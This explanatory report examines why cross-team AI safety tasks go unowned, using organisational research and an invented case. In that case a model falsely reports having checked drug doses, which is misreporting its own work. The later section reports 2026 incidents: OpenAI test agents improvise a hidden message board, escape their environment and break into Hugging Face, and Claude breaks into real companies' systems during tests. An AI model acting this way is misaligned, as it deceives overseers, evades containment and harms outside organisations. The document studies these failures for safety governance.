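# Why safety work that falls between teams goes undone in AI developers

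## How AI developers and deployers divide up safety work

AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models. Deployers are organisations that use those models, such as a hospital that has one summarise patient records or a bank that has one answer customers. Both divide the work of keeping a model safe among specialised teams, because few people who can find a flaw in a training method can also interpret a contract or catch an intruder. Most safety tasks fit inside one team, but some need several, such as following up an odd test result, watching a model after release, or checking what an outside partner has set up. These tasks can go undone even when every team does its own job well.

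### The usual teams

Names and borders vary, but a large developer will usually have most of the following.

| Team | What it does | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Trains a raw model on very large amounts of text and other data | A model that can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant |
| Post-training | Trains the raw model further, with examples and rewards, until it follows instructions | A version ready for testing, often with newer versions close behind |
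| Alignment research | Studies whether models pursue aims their developer did not intend, and how to prevent it | Findings and methods |
| Evaluations | Tests what a model can do and how it behaves | Scores and reports |
| Security | Protects models, data and computers from theft and sabotage | Access rules and alerts |
| Safeguards, or trust and safety | Writes rules for users, builds filters, looks for misuse and bans offenders | Blocked requests, closed accounts, reports on misuse |
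| Product | Turns the model into something people can buy, sets launch dates, talks to customers | Features and a release plan |
| Policy | Deals with governments and drafts public commitments | Promises that other teams must then keep |
| Legal | Reads contracts and laws | Advice, and reports to authorities |

Real companies divide safety work less neatly. In *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI described a preparedness team that forecasts and measures dangerous capabilities, research teams for safety and alignment, and platform safety teams. The platform safety teams write the usage policies, monitor the model in production, act against abusers and "feed the learnings back to the upstream safety teams", but OpenAI did not specify which upstream team should receive them.

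In its Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026), Anthropic groups most of its goals under security, safeguards, alignment and policy, and warns that many of them will require people to coordinate across departments and reporting lines. These areas also overlap. When Anthropic set up a research team to work alongside its Safeguards organisation, the new team's subjects included ways of monitoring models for misalignment, which is also the alignment team's concern. Overlap can be useful because two teams may catch what one would miss, but it also makes it easier for each team to assume that the other is looking for a problem.

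Companies also divide the same work in different ways. Anthropic's headings are mostly functions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the work by stage into research, use inside the company, and release to the public, with a separate heading for incident response. OpenAI's specialists on dangerous capabilities divide by subject into cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement. Teams divided by stage are most likely to miss problems at the hand-over from one stage to the next, while teams divided by subject are most likely to miss problems that fit none of their subjects.

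The division of safety work also keeps changing. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (The Next Web, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after its models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the research leaders for each subject all reported to its head of safety. Neither side disputes that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for the separate subjects. This arrangement puts the analysis next to the engineering, which the article acknowledges as a benefit, but it leaves no single team with an overview of all the risks.

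A job that connects teams can change hands quickly, as OpenAI's head of preparedness role did. OpenAI advertised the job in December 2025 with a base salary of $550,000, and SiliconANGLE (2025) described it as work "across research, policy and product teams". According to The Next Web, the person hired started in February 2026 and moved to a narrower role after about five months.

### Outside evaluators and deployers

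Developers also let outsiders test their models. OpenAI says that it has worked on frontier risks with METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that specialise in evaluating AI systems, and that the American and British governments' AI safety institutes tested its o1 models. These evaluators used to work mostly from outside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from within the company. Outside evaluators can find and describe problems, sometimes better than staff can, but they cannot change the training or postpone the launch, so an employee has to take on each problem they find.

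When a hospital deploys a model it has bought access to, its purchasing, IT, compliance and clinical staff each see part of how the model behaves in use. It is often unclear where the developer's duties end and the hospital's begin. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the roles also blur, because a company that buys a model may train it further and so become a producer as well as a customer. They found no standard way to list who is responsible for what where two organisations' systems meet, and they expect blind spots there.

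### One warning sign, from test to stop

In this invented case, a developer plans to release a new model in ten days. A hospital has early access and is trying the model out on patient summaries.

An engineer on the evaluations team runs the model on 500 fictitious patient records. For each one, the model has to write a summary and check the prescribed dose against a drug database. In six runs, the model reports that it has checked the dose, but the log contains no database query. All six doses happen to be right, so the automatic scoring marks the runs as passes. The engineer delivers the score, as her job requires, and also posts the six logs in a shared chat channel with a question mark. This is the first join, a point where one team's work ends and no team's job description covers the next step. In this case, nobody is responsible for following up on oddities that leave the score unchanged.

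A researcher on the alignment team sees the post because he happens to follow the channel. He runs the test 5,000 times and finds 70 false claims, a rate of 1.4 per cent. He guesses that training rewarded the model for saying it had done a check, whether or not it had. The post-training team could confirm this, but it has since produced two newer versions, one of which will be released. Somebody therefore has to repeat the test on the version customers will get, and this is the second task that falls between teams. The evaluations team runs its standard tests on whatever the post-training team sends, the post-training team sends a version when its own work is finished, and the researcher is pursuing a research question and isn't responsible for a release. Any of them could repeat the test in an afternoon.

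Suppose the researcher does the rerun himself and the false claims are still there. It would now help to know whether the hospital has seen any. The safeguards team monitors live use, but its detectors are designed to catch people misusing the model, so they don't flag a model that misreports its own work. The product team talks to the hospital every week, but it files inaccuracies as bugs and ranks them by how many customers complain. Security rightly keeps patient data away from researchers. At the hospital, the IT department keeps the tool running, and the doctors assume that the developer has tested the dose check. Nobody at the developer or the hospital is responsible for asking whether false claims have appeared there, so there is a third gap, this time between two organisations. The researcher persuades a product manager to call the hospital, which finds four cases.

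At this developer, a review committee advises on releases and the chief executive's deputy decides. The deputy can't reasonably rule on a chat thread, so someone must turn it into a proposal that sets out what to stop, the evidence for stopping it, and what would be lost by stopping it. Evaluations writes such proposals for the dangers the company has agreed to track, but these don't include false claims about dose checks, which leaves a fourth gap between teams. The researcher writes two pages over a weekend, the head of safety puts them before the committee, the committee advises delay, and the deputy holds the release. Product pauses the hospital trial the same morning. Legal works out what the company owes the hospital under its contract and whether it must notify a regulator.

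The story ends well only because an engineer posted logs in chat without being asked and a researcher kept taking on work outside his job. Without the engineer's post, the release would have gone ahead, with every team on schedule.

Companies act more easily on warnings they have planned for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and specifies which safeguards each level of capability requires. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that when tests suggested the company's model Astra might reach the highest level for cybersecurity, OpenAI ran further evaluations, concluded that it did, and required stronger safeguards for its release. OpenAI had set the measure, the threshold and the consequence before the result came in, whereas the dose check had none of the three.

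A second formal route handles incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, of May 2026, describes how the company detects a possible safety incident, judges its severity, notifies the "appropriate internal teams", investigates the cause and considers whether it must report to the authorities. An employee or a customer's support ticket can start the process. The public text does not specify which teams these are, though OpenAI's internal response plan may well do so. The process starts only when somebody decides that what they have seen might be an incident, and six runs with a passing score are unlikely to give that impression.

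### Owners, unowned tasks and decision rights

An **owner** is the person or team expected to do a task, with the authority and time to do it. An **unowned task** is a task the organisation needs done that has no owner. **Decision rights** are the recognised authority to make a given decision, such as whether to stop a test or withdraw a model.

Risk owners need authority and time because a company can easily name someone without giving them either. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models whose risks could spread across society, similarly asks developers who sign it to assign the management of those risks to the executives who run the activities that create them, such as the head of research. These executives should delegate parts of the duty to managers below them. The Code also asks that everyone with such a duty get suitable staff,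 money, information and computing power. Even on naming risk owners, nine of the twelve companies reviewed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 25 per cent or less.

Owning a risk is still much broader than owning a task. An executive may be responsible for every harm a model could do and not know that six logs are waiting in a chat channel. The Code also calls for a different executive, with no responsibility for research or products, to support and monitor the risk management, and for other people to oversee it and vouch for it. This guards against a head of product assessing their own work, but it also adds boundaries between roles where work can be missed.

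The person responsible for a piece of safety work often can't make the decisions that depend on it. In the invented case, the engineer who owned the test had no say over the release, and the deputy who could stop the release didn't know for a week that there was anything to decide. OpenAI's 2025 framework divides responsibility in much the same way. An advisory group of company leaders makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The chief executive may also decide without the group. Some of this may have changed since, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

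These terms distinguish four situations that look the same from outside, because in each the model is released with its flaw.

1. *Nobody had the task.* No one's job includes repeating the dose test on the version that will ship.
2. *Several people had the task, and each relied on the others.* Safeguards and product are both supposed to pick up trouble at the hospital, and each assumes that the other has called.
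3. *Someone had the task without the authority or the time.* A manager asks the researcher to check the hospital's logs, but he has no access to patient data and two deadlines that week.
4. *The owner knew and decided against acting.* The deputy reads the two pages, finds 1.4 per cent tolerable and releases the model on schedule.

Only the first three are ownership failures. The deputy's choice may be the worst mistake of the four, but the deputy had the facts and the power to act on them, so a clearer division of labour would not have changed the outcome. The issue there is accountability, or whether the deputy must explain the choice to someone who can judge it and impose consequences.

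The line between a task that no one owns and a decision against acting is not always clear. If a chief executive launches despite an advisory committee's call for delay, that is a decision against acting, because the chief executive knew of the committee's concerns and had the authority to decide. The committee's members may well still feel that they had a duty without authority. A harder case is an executive who refuses year after year to pay for a monitoring job, because the monitoring has no owner but the executive knowingly chose not to fund it. Telling such cases apart requires knowing who had heard what and who could have acted on it, which outsiders seldom see.

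The questions are why tasks of the first three kinds go undone in companies with so many people working on safety, who takes them on when somebody does, and what keeps them getting done after that person changes jobs.

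## How a safety task ends up without an owner

In the invented hospital case, every team did its job, but the false dose checks would have reached customers if two people hadn't done extra work. Researchers who study organisations can explain such gaps without assuming anyone was lazy or dishonest. A rival explanation is that companies know about the gaps and tolerate them.

### The structural argument

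The argument goes like this:

1. When a company divides a job among teams, it creates new tasks at the points where the teams' work has to fit together.
2. The people who plan the division think hard about what each team will do and much less about how to join the results.
3. People mostly do the tasks that their managers give them and judge them on.
4. So the tasks at the joins go undone, unless somebody happens to take them on.

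The number of possible connections between teams grows faster than the number of teams. Nine teams, as in the typical developer described earlier, make 36 pairs, and a tenth would add nine more. Most pairs need little from each other, but somebody still has to work out which ones need more.

Heath and Staudenmayer (2000), in *Coordination neglect*, argue that planners overlook how the parts of a task fit together because of their everyday ideas about organising. Planners show partition focus when they put more effort into dividing a large task than into putting it back together. They also tend to show component focus, which is improving one part of a tightly linked whole, usually by investing in specialists. For example, an AI developer worried about dishonest models might hire five more evaluators, who then find more odd logs that nobody follows up.

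Even when people try to join the parts, they often communicate too little. Heath and Staudenmayer attribute this to the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty of imagining not knowing something you know. The problem is worse between specialists in different fields, who also have to translate for each other. A claimed check with no database query is obviously a problem to the engineer who posted the six logs, but a product manager might see six correct doses in the same logs.

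These are failures of coordination, not motivation. *Coordination Problems in the Theory of the Firm* (2010), a post on the blog Organizations and Markets, complains that scholars have written far more about motivation than coordination, although highly motivated people often fail badly at organising themselves. The two need different remedies. A safety bonus might make every team at the developer work harder on its own part, but it wouldn't make any of them responsible for repeating the dose test.

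People generally stick to what their managers assign, but the researcher in the hospital case didn't, and real engineers often don't either.

### Measurements from engines and cars

Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles (2004), in *The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development*, measured how often teams fail to discuss the places where their work meets. They studied the development of a large aircraft engine at Pratt & Whitney. The engine had 54 components in eight systems, such as the fan and the low-pressure turbine, and a separate team designed each component. The researchers asked experienced engineers which components depended on which others, for instance because one passed heat or vibration to another. They also asked the teams whom they had gone to for technical information during the detailed design, and compared the two sets of answers.

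The engineers named 569 dependencies out of a possible 2,862. In 220 of them (39 per cent), the team whose component depended on another reported no direct exchange with the team designing that other component. A dependency that the two teams don't discuss is an **unattended interface**.

Most of the unattended interfaces were between teams in different groups. Pratt & Whitney had put the 54 teams into eight groups, one for each system. Sosa and colleagues report in the online supplement to their paper that teams discussed 81 per cent of the dependencies within a group but only 48 per cent of those between groups. By those figures, about 176 of the 220 unattended interfaces crossed a group boundary.

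Teams in different groups discussed 54 per cent of the strong dependencies between them and 45 per cent of the weak ones, a difference small enough to be chance. Engineers later told the researchers that they had mistaken many of the strong dependencies for weak ones, so nobody had planned how to deal with them.

Some of the 220 were probably harmless. Many were weak, and within groups a third team often passed on the information. Pratt & Whitney also had six teams whose job was to make the engine work as a whole, but the researchers left them out of this comparison because they talked to almost everyone. Both dependencies and conversations were concentrated inside the groups. Once the researchers allowed for that, teams matched their conversations to their dependencies better across boundaries than within them, though there was much less conversation across boundaries to begin with.

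Two of the missed dependencies were expensive. One led to overloaded parts in early tests, so the company had to redesign components and rebuild the test engines. The other shortened the life of a critical component. Nobody discovered it until the first engines had entered service, when it cost far more to fix.

Pratt & Whitney had tried to prevent this. Its teams regularly updated a shared requirements document, which was meant partly to get them talking to each other. But the teams still had to find some connections themselves. One turbine team realised it needed to meet a fan team because a fan test would send high loads through the whole engine. In two other cases, the teams kept to the written requirements, as the company had asked, and saw no need to meet. They missed loads between their parts that the document didn't list, and these caused problems later.

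Gokpinar, Hopp and Iravani (2010), in *The Impact of Misalignment of Organizational Structure and Product Architecture on Quality*, looked for the effects of such mismatches in finished cars. At a large car maker, they compared how closely subsystems were connected with how much their engineers communicated. They used the term "coordination deficit" for cases where engineers communicated too little given the connections between their subsystems. Hopp told Reliable Plant, an industry publication, that they first considered surveying the engineers, but many had since changed jobs. The company refused access to emails and phone records as too intrusive, so the researchers worked out who had dealt with whom from engineering change orders, which record design changes.

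Subsystems with larger deficits had more warranty claims in both the 2005 and 2006 model years, even after the researchers controlled for earlier claims, the number of parts and engineers, and the share of new parts. The effect was modest: in 2006, a subsystem whose deficit was one standard deviation above average would have about 0.17 more warranty incidents, compared with an average of 4.5. This doesn't prove that missing conversations caused the faults, but controlling for earlier claims makes it less likely that the link exists only because some subsystems were always troublesome.

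Hopp told Reliable Plant that, by his estimate, inadequate communication explains roughly 20 per cent of design problems. Managers in the industry had told him that design accounts for about 40 per cent of quality problems, so inadequate communication in design would explain about 8 per cent of all quality problems.

The deficits were largest in subsystems of medium complexity. Hopp's explanation is that everybody expects the most complex systems to be difficult and gives them plenty of attention, while simple ones need little coordination. AI developers may well overlook problems of medium complexity too, such as a model that misreports 1.4 per cent of its dose checks. They set thresholds and form committees for biological weapons and cyberattacks, and a trivial bug needs only one engineer.

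Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for an AI developer, so the size of the gaps there is a guess. The connections between an engine's components stay the same for years, whereas AI developers reorganise their teams and replace their models within months, so they should miss more dependencies. But open chat channels make it easier to come across another team's problem by accident.

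### Finding the gap with a table

A developer could use the same method on a small scale. The table below lists four tasks related to the hospital case and marks each team that has something the task requires.

| Task | Evaluations | Post-training | Safeguards | Product | Have these teams discussed it? | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the standard tests on each new version | needed | needed | | | Yes | Evaluations |
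| Repeat the dose test on the version for release | needed | needed | | | No | None |
| Look for false claims at the hospital | needed | | needed | needed | No | None |
| Tell the hospital about known flaws | needed | | | needed | Yes | None |

To fill in the team columns, someone works out what each task requires and which team has it. Repeating the dose test, for instance, requires the test, which the evaluations team has, and the version customers will get, which the post-training team has. Information about whether the teams have discussed the task should come from a different source, such as the team members, because a manager who answers both questions will tend to assume that teams that ought to talk do. An unattended interface is any row in which a task needs several teams and they haven't discussed it.

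The evaluations and post-training teams talk constantly about the standard tests, so a chart of who meets whom would show them as well connected. The gap appears only because the table lists the dose test as a separate task. Sosa and colleagues recorded whether two teams exchanged any information during the design phase, so their count would miss gaps like this.

A task can lack an owner even when teams discuss the problem regularly. The evaluations and product teams discuss the known flaws every week, but each expects the other to write to the hospital about them.

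A table like this can contain only the tasks that somebody has thought of. Of the 423 exchanges that Sosa and colleagues found between component teams, 74 matched no dependency on the list made by Pratt & Whitney's experts, and some of those conversations were about critical dependencies that the experts had missed. Unexpected conversations are therefore worth looking into. If an alignment researcher keeps reading the evaluations team's chat channel, the table may need another row.

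### When several people could act

Either the safeguards team or the product team could call the hospital, and each might leave it to the other. People feel less obliged to act when they know others could act too, which psychologists call **diffusion of responsibility**.

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) put students in separate rooms for what the students believed was a discussion over an intercom. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the students couldn't talk to each other. They then heard a recording of what seemed to be another participant having an epileptic seizure and begging for help, until the line cut out after about two minutes. The researchers varied how many other people each student thought were listening, and timed how long the student took to leave the room and report the seizure.

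| People who could hear, including the student | Students who reported it before the line cut out | Average time to respond | Chance that at least one person would have helped by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

Darley and Latané suggest that a bystander in a group feels only part of the duty to help and expects only part of the blame for not helping. Bystanders who can't see what the others are doing can also tell themselves that someone must already have gone for help. The students who stayed in their rooms weren't indifferent. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. The researchers thought these students were still deciding whether to help.

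The last column of the table uses the researchers' own formula. If each of *n* people helps with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With five people at 31 per cent each, the chance is 84 per cent, almost the same as for one person alone. But the victim would have waited longer for help in the larger group. After 45 seconds, a lone bystander had about an even chance of having helped, while the chance that any of the five had helped was zero. When a model is due for release in ten days, doing a safety task late can be as bad as not doing it.

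Later research has confirmed the effect on individuals but found it weaker in some situations. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations, usually considered a small to medium effect. The reduction was smaller when the situation was dangerous and when the bystanders weren't strangers to each other.

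In *Would I be Helped*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander stepped in to calm things down or help a victim in 91 per cent of them, and on average almost four people did. Each additional bystander raised the odds that somebody would help by about 10 per cent. Even if each person is less likely to act when more people are around, the victim may still be more likely to get help.

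It would therefore be wrong to conclude that a problem is safer with one team watching than with five. But a street fight is unusually easy to recognise, and everyone there can see whether somebody has stepped in. Six logs with correct doses don't look like an emergency, and nobody on the product team can see whether the safeguards team has already called the hospital. In that respect, teams in a company are closer to the students in their separate rooms, although unlike the students, they can ask each other.

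Diffusion of responsibility also requires that several people know about the problem. If the engineer had never posted the logs, nobody could have left them for someone else to deal with.

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described **the problem of many hands** in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to say afterwards which of them is morally responsible for the result. This problem is about assigning blame after the event, so it differs from diffusion of responsibility, which is about whether people act while they still can.

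Leaving a task to others and difficulty in placing blame can each occur without the other. Suppose every task in the hospital case has an owner who does it with reasonable care, but a weak test, an ambiguous manual and a tired doctor together lead to a wrong dose. It is hard to say who should answer for the harm, even though nobody left a task to somebody else. Or suppose the product team leaves the decision to the safeguards team, although the company's rules plainly assign it to the product team. The blame is then easy to place, however many people worked on the model.

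The two can reinforce each other. If people expect that nobody can trace a failure to them, they have less reason to prevent it. Darley and Latané make a similar point about shared blame. But naming a culprit afterwards won't necessarily give the task an owner. A developer could dismiss the head of evaluations over the false dose checks and still have nobody to repeat the test on the next model.

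Thompson didn't think the difficulty excused anyone. He argued against blaming only the person at the top and against blaming the organisation as a whole. He wanted to judge individual officials by what they did and could have known. In the hospital case, this would mean asking what the product manager knew about the six logs and whether ignorance of them was excusable.

### Gaps that companies tolerate

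Contrary to the structural argument's assumption, planners may see the gaps between teams and leave them open because closing them would take money or time. Managers at AI developers know that work can fall between teams, and they employ people to prevent this in product launches. If such a company leaves the same safety task undone for two years, someone very likely noticed.

If the invented developer gave the repeat test an owner, it would lose more than an engineer's afternoon, because an owner with real authority will sometimes delay a release, and a competitor may release first. Looking for false claims at the hospital could hurt the developer even more, because if it finds four of them, it may have to tell its other customers and a regulator. As long as nobody looks, it can truthfully say that it knows of no such problem.

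Managers may fix the gaps that hurt their own company and postpone those that hurt only outsiders, each time for a respectable reason such as a deadline. After some years, most of the remaining gaps will be ones that hurt other people. The pattern would look deliberate even though nobody planned it and each postponement was an ordinary decision about priorities. This is the most convincing version of the rival explanation, because it requires neither a conspiracy nor unusually callous managers.

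In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt policies and departments partly because outsiders expect them to. When these interfere with daily work, the organisation keeps them on paper and lets the work go on separately, which is called **decoupling**. It also avoids inspecting the work closely, since an inspection would show the gap between the two. An AI developer could in this way have a safety policy and a team that both cover a task, and still not do the task.

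*The Logic of Strategic Ignorance* (2012) examines how the American drug regulator handled Ketek, an antibiotic linked to liver failure. Its author, Linsey McGoey, argues that ignorance can be an asset, for example by helping people deny liability after a disaster. **Strategic ignorance** goes further than failing to look, because the people involved benefit from the ignorance and have a reason to preserve it.

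Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) describes a possible case of decoupling. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to "halt further development" of a model at the critical level of risk until it has specified adequate safeguards. After the attack on Hugging Face, some safety experts suggested that the company might already have passed that point. The framework is voluntary, although EU law has required leading developers to have such a policy since August 2025. Meyer and Rowan would expect a policy to drift away from practice under this kind of outside pressure.

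Pressure on a company doesn't show that its safety policy was decoupled from its practice. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the models had been running with reduced safeguards during the tests. To call this decoupling, we would need to know whether anybody at OpenAI had judged the main model to be at the critical level before the incident and carried on regardless. If nobody was responsible for making that judgement in time, the task had no owner. If somebody judged in good faith that the model was below the threshold, the policy may have worked as written and still failed to prevent the harm. OpenAI later required stronger safeguards for Astra's release, which is evidence that the policy does affect what the company does, at least when a release is at stake.

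A dedicated safety team may not prevent decoupling either. In discussing the changes to OpenAI's preparedness work, The Next Web pointed out that a central team can become a place where warnings are filed and not acted on. Moving the specialists into the teams that build the models might avoid that, or it might make it easier to put a product deadline ahead of safety. The outcome depends on whether the specialists can still delay a release once they work for the people who want to ship it.

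### Why uptime has someone on call

Both explanations have to account for why companies do manage some tasks that cross teams, such as keeping an online service running. The service may depend on separate teams for the network, the database, the application and payments, and any of them can bring it down. Yet if it fails at three in the morning, an automatic alert usually wakes a particular engineer who is assigned to respond, has time to do so, and has the authority to call in people from other teams and undo the latest change.

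Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes a thorough version of this arrangement, in which teams agree on a reliability target for a service and treat the permitted amount of failure as a budget. A target of 99.9 per cent allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If the budget runs out, the team can stop releasing new features until the service is reliable again.

So a task that crosses teams can still have an owner. The structural argument allows for this, since planners may pay attention to a particular boundary between teams, but it needs to explain why they pay attention to this one. Under the rival explanation, they do so because an outage costs the company money every minute. False dose checks may cost it nothing for months, while patients bear the risk.

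Money can't be the whole explanation, though. Pratt & Whitney had a strong reason to find the load that shortened the life of its engine component, and it paid heavily for missing it. The car maker had to deal with the warranty claims on its own cars. Unlike these faults, an outage is obvious. Customers complain within minutes, and nobody disputes that the service is down. The engine fault stayed hidden until the engines were in use, so Pratt & Whitney gave nobody the task of checking for it, despite badly wanting to avoid it.

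Acting on an outage is also easier than acting on a safety warning. Undoing last night's change seldom upsets anyone, so a company can safely leave the decision to whoever is on call. A safety warning may mean holding back a new model for two weeks, which upsets many people, and someone first has to decide whether a rate of 1.4 per cent is bad enough to justify the delay. Even a developer that cared about patients as much as about revenue would find it harder to put someone on call for safety warnings.

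It seems that a task that falls between teams gets an owner when somebody who can assign it notices that it isn't being done and has a reason to commit resources to it. Coordination neglect explains why people fail to notice, and the rival explanation covers why they notice but don't commit the resources. Uptime meets both conditions, so that example alone can't show which one is missing when a safety task goes undone.

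Managers' response to learning about a gap is better evidence. At Pratt & Whitney, managers learned from the study which dependencies their teams had missed. For the next engine, they set up new teams or extended the duties of existing ones to cover the critical dependencies, including those behind the two expensive failures. We would expect this response from people who had overlooked the dependencies. If managers at an AI developer hear about a gap, have the authority to close it and leave it open through several releases, neglect is a poor explanation. Neglect is still possible when a gap stays open after a warning, because the warning may have reached only someone without that authority.

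## Warnings missed at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. In October, Anthropic also disclosed that one of its models had sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a murder. In all three cases, staff had noticed signs of trouble, or company records contained them, weeks or months before the company acted. If these delays happened because work fell between teams, the warnings should have stopped where nobody had the job of taking them further, rather than reaching someone who understood them and had the power to act.

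This is hard to settle because the companies wrote most of the record. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident concentrates on the models and the network and doesn't identify the people who saw the early signs. OpenAI is separately reviewing how its staff respond to such incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company follows a "blameless postmortem culture", which means studying a failure without looking for a culprit. That makes it easier for staff to speak openly, but accounts written this way tend to leave out whose job a task was.

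### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In the months before the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, OpenAI was training and testing a research model it never meant to release. Some of the tests belonged to ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The models worked as agents, copies that each pursue a task with tools such as a command line, and they were supposed to stay inside closed environments. They could fetch software packages from Artifactory, a storage service on OpenAI's research network. In May, agents began leaving each other messages in Artifactory, and some found a way through it to the open internet.

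| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Unknown |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged probing of the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
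| 4 to 6 July | Artifactory failed under the agents' traffic. Responders found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of it | They took it offline, rebuilt it and told its maker about the flaw |
| 7 July | Nothing new, as far as is known | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 11 to 13 July | Nothing, as far as is known, while agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16 and 17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
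| 19 and 20 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity around Artifactory, and responders then found stolen Hugging Face credentials | They stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

The first sighting came 46 days before the intrusion. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* concluded that the company "knew in late May" that its models were reaching the internet. That knowledge stayed within one team. According to OpenAI, even on 5 and 6 July the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent to leaders" responsible for detecting and responding to incidents.

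This is odd because the responders on 27 June had found the message board, so the incident response operation already had the information more than a week before its leaders missed it. The information may have been lost between on-call shifts, or between staff and their managers. Either gap would be within the same operation, so the structural argument about gaps between specialised teams fits the May warning better than the later ones.

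Some of OpenAI's admissions are also more credible than others. The company had no reason to invent the May sighting, which was embarrassing. Its statement that its leaders did not know is more convenient for the company, and so far nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed it.

Probably nobody had the task of following up the sighting in May. OpenAI has since written that recognising this kind of behaviour can require specialists in alignment, safety, security and post-training to work together, and it has promised to specify which of them must take part in a response. That promise suggests the team in May did not know exactly whom to call. But the team may have reported what it saw at once to someone who understood it and decided not to act, in which case the task did have an owner.

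The sighting in May was perhaps the most valuable of the warnings. The research model that led the attack did part of its training while the message board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded some agents for improvising such channels, and that the more serious unauthorised exchanges between agents increased sharply during one training run. If someone had followed up the sighting, OpenAI could have closed both openings before the model had much practice using them.

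On-call staff were responsible for handling alerts like the one in June, and they investigated it, found the source and gave their advice. Nothing suggests that they wanted to stop the test, so the case best fits an owner who knew about the problem and decided against acting. They may also have lacked the authority and the means to stop the test, since OpenAI now lists "pausing or terminating affected activity" among the decision rights it needs to clarify and is building tools that let responders halt a test quickly. But that would matter only if they had wanted to stop it. The response to the June alert therefore counts against the idea that unowned tasks explain the whole incident.

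It is less certain how much the on-call staff knew. Agents had obtained administrator access to Artifactory the evening before, but OpenAI describes responders finding evidence of it only on 5 July, so the on-call staff may have thought the situation was less serious than it was. OpenAI also doesn't say who received their advice or whether anyone monitored the test afterwards. The agents continued for another week, until Artifactory stopped working.

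When Artifactory failed in July, OpenAI responded within a day, much as a company would to any other outage. Its responders dealt with the break-in they could see. Someone also needed to work out what the agents had been doing on Artifactory since May before the tests resumed, but there is no sign that anyone had this task. The tests resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight UTC on 8 July an agent reached the internet through the rebuilt service.

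OpenAI doesn't say who approved the restart. "Approving restoration" is another of the decision rights it plans to clarify, so perhaps it was unclear at the time who held that right. The restart probably mattered more than the advice of 27 June. Later tests could still have gone wrong even if OpenAI had stopped that one test in June, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face used a different flaw from the one OpenAI had just fixed. But those agents couldn't have attacked that week if OpenAI had kept all the cybersecurity tests off until someone could explain the messages.

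The May sighting and the July restart therefore seem to be cases where no one had been assigned the task, although the evidence for both is indirect. The people responsible for assessing the June alert seem to have misjudged it.

OpenAI already had software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had mostly used this on models that its own staff used for coding, and less on research runs. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Someone at OpenAI was evidently responsible for monitoring coding agents. It isn't known whether anyone had the job of extending that monitoring to research but lacked the time, or whether nobody had thought of it as a job.

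### Anthropic and Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic started on 23 July, found suspicious runs that day and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day, out of 141,006 runs, it had identified three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. All three involved test environments from Irregular, an outside company that builds and helps run cybersecurity tests.

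In the tests, Claude had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew until the review. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) gave the same explanation, but its source was Anthropic. In the most serious incident, Claude got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic notified Irregular and the three victims on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the incidents.

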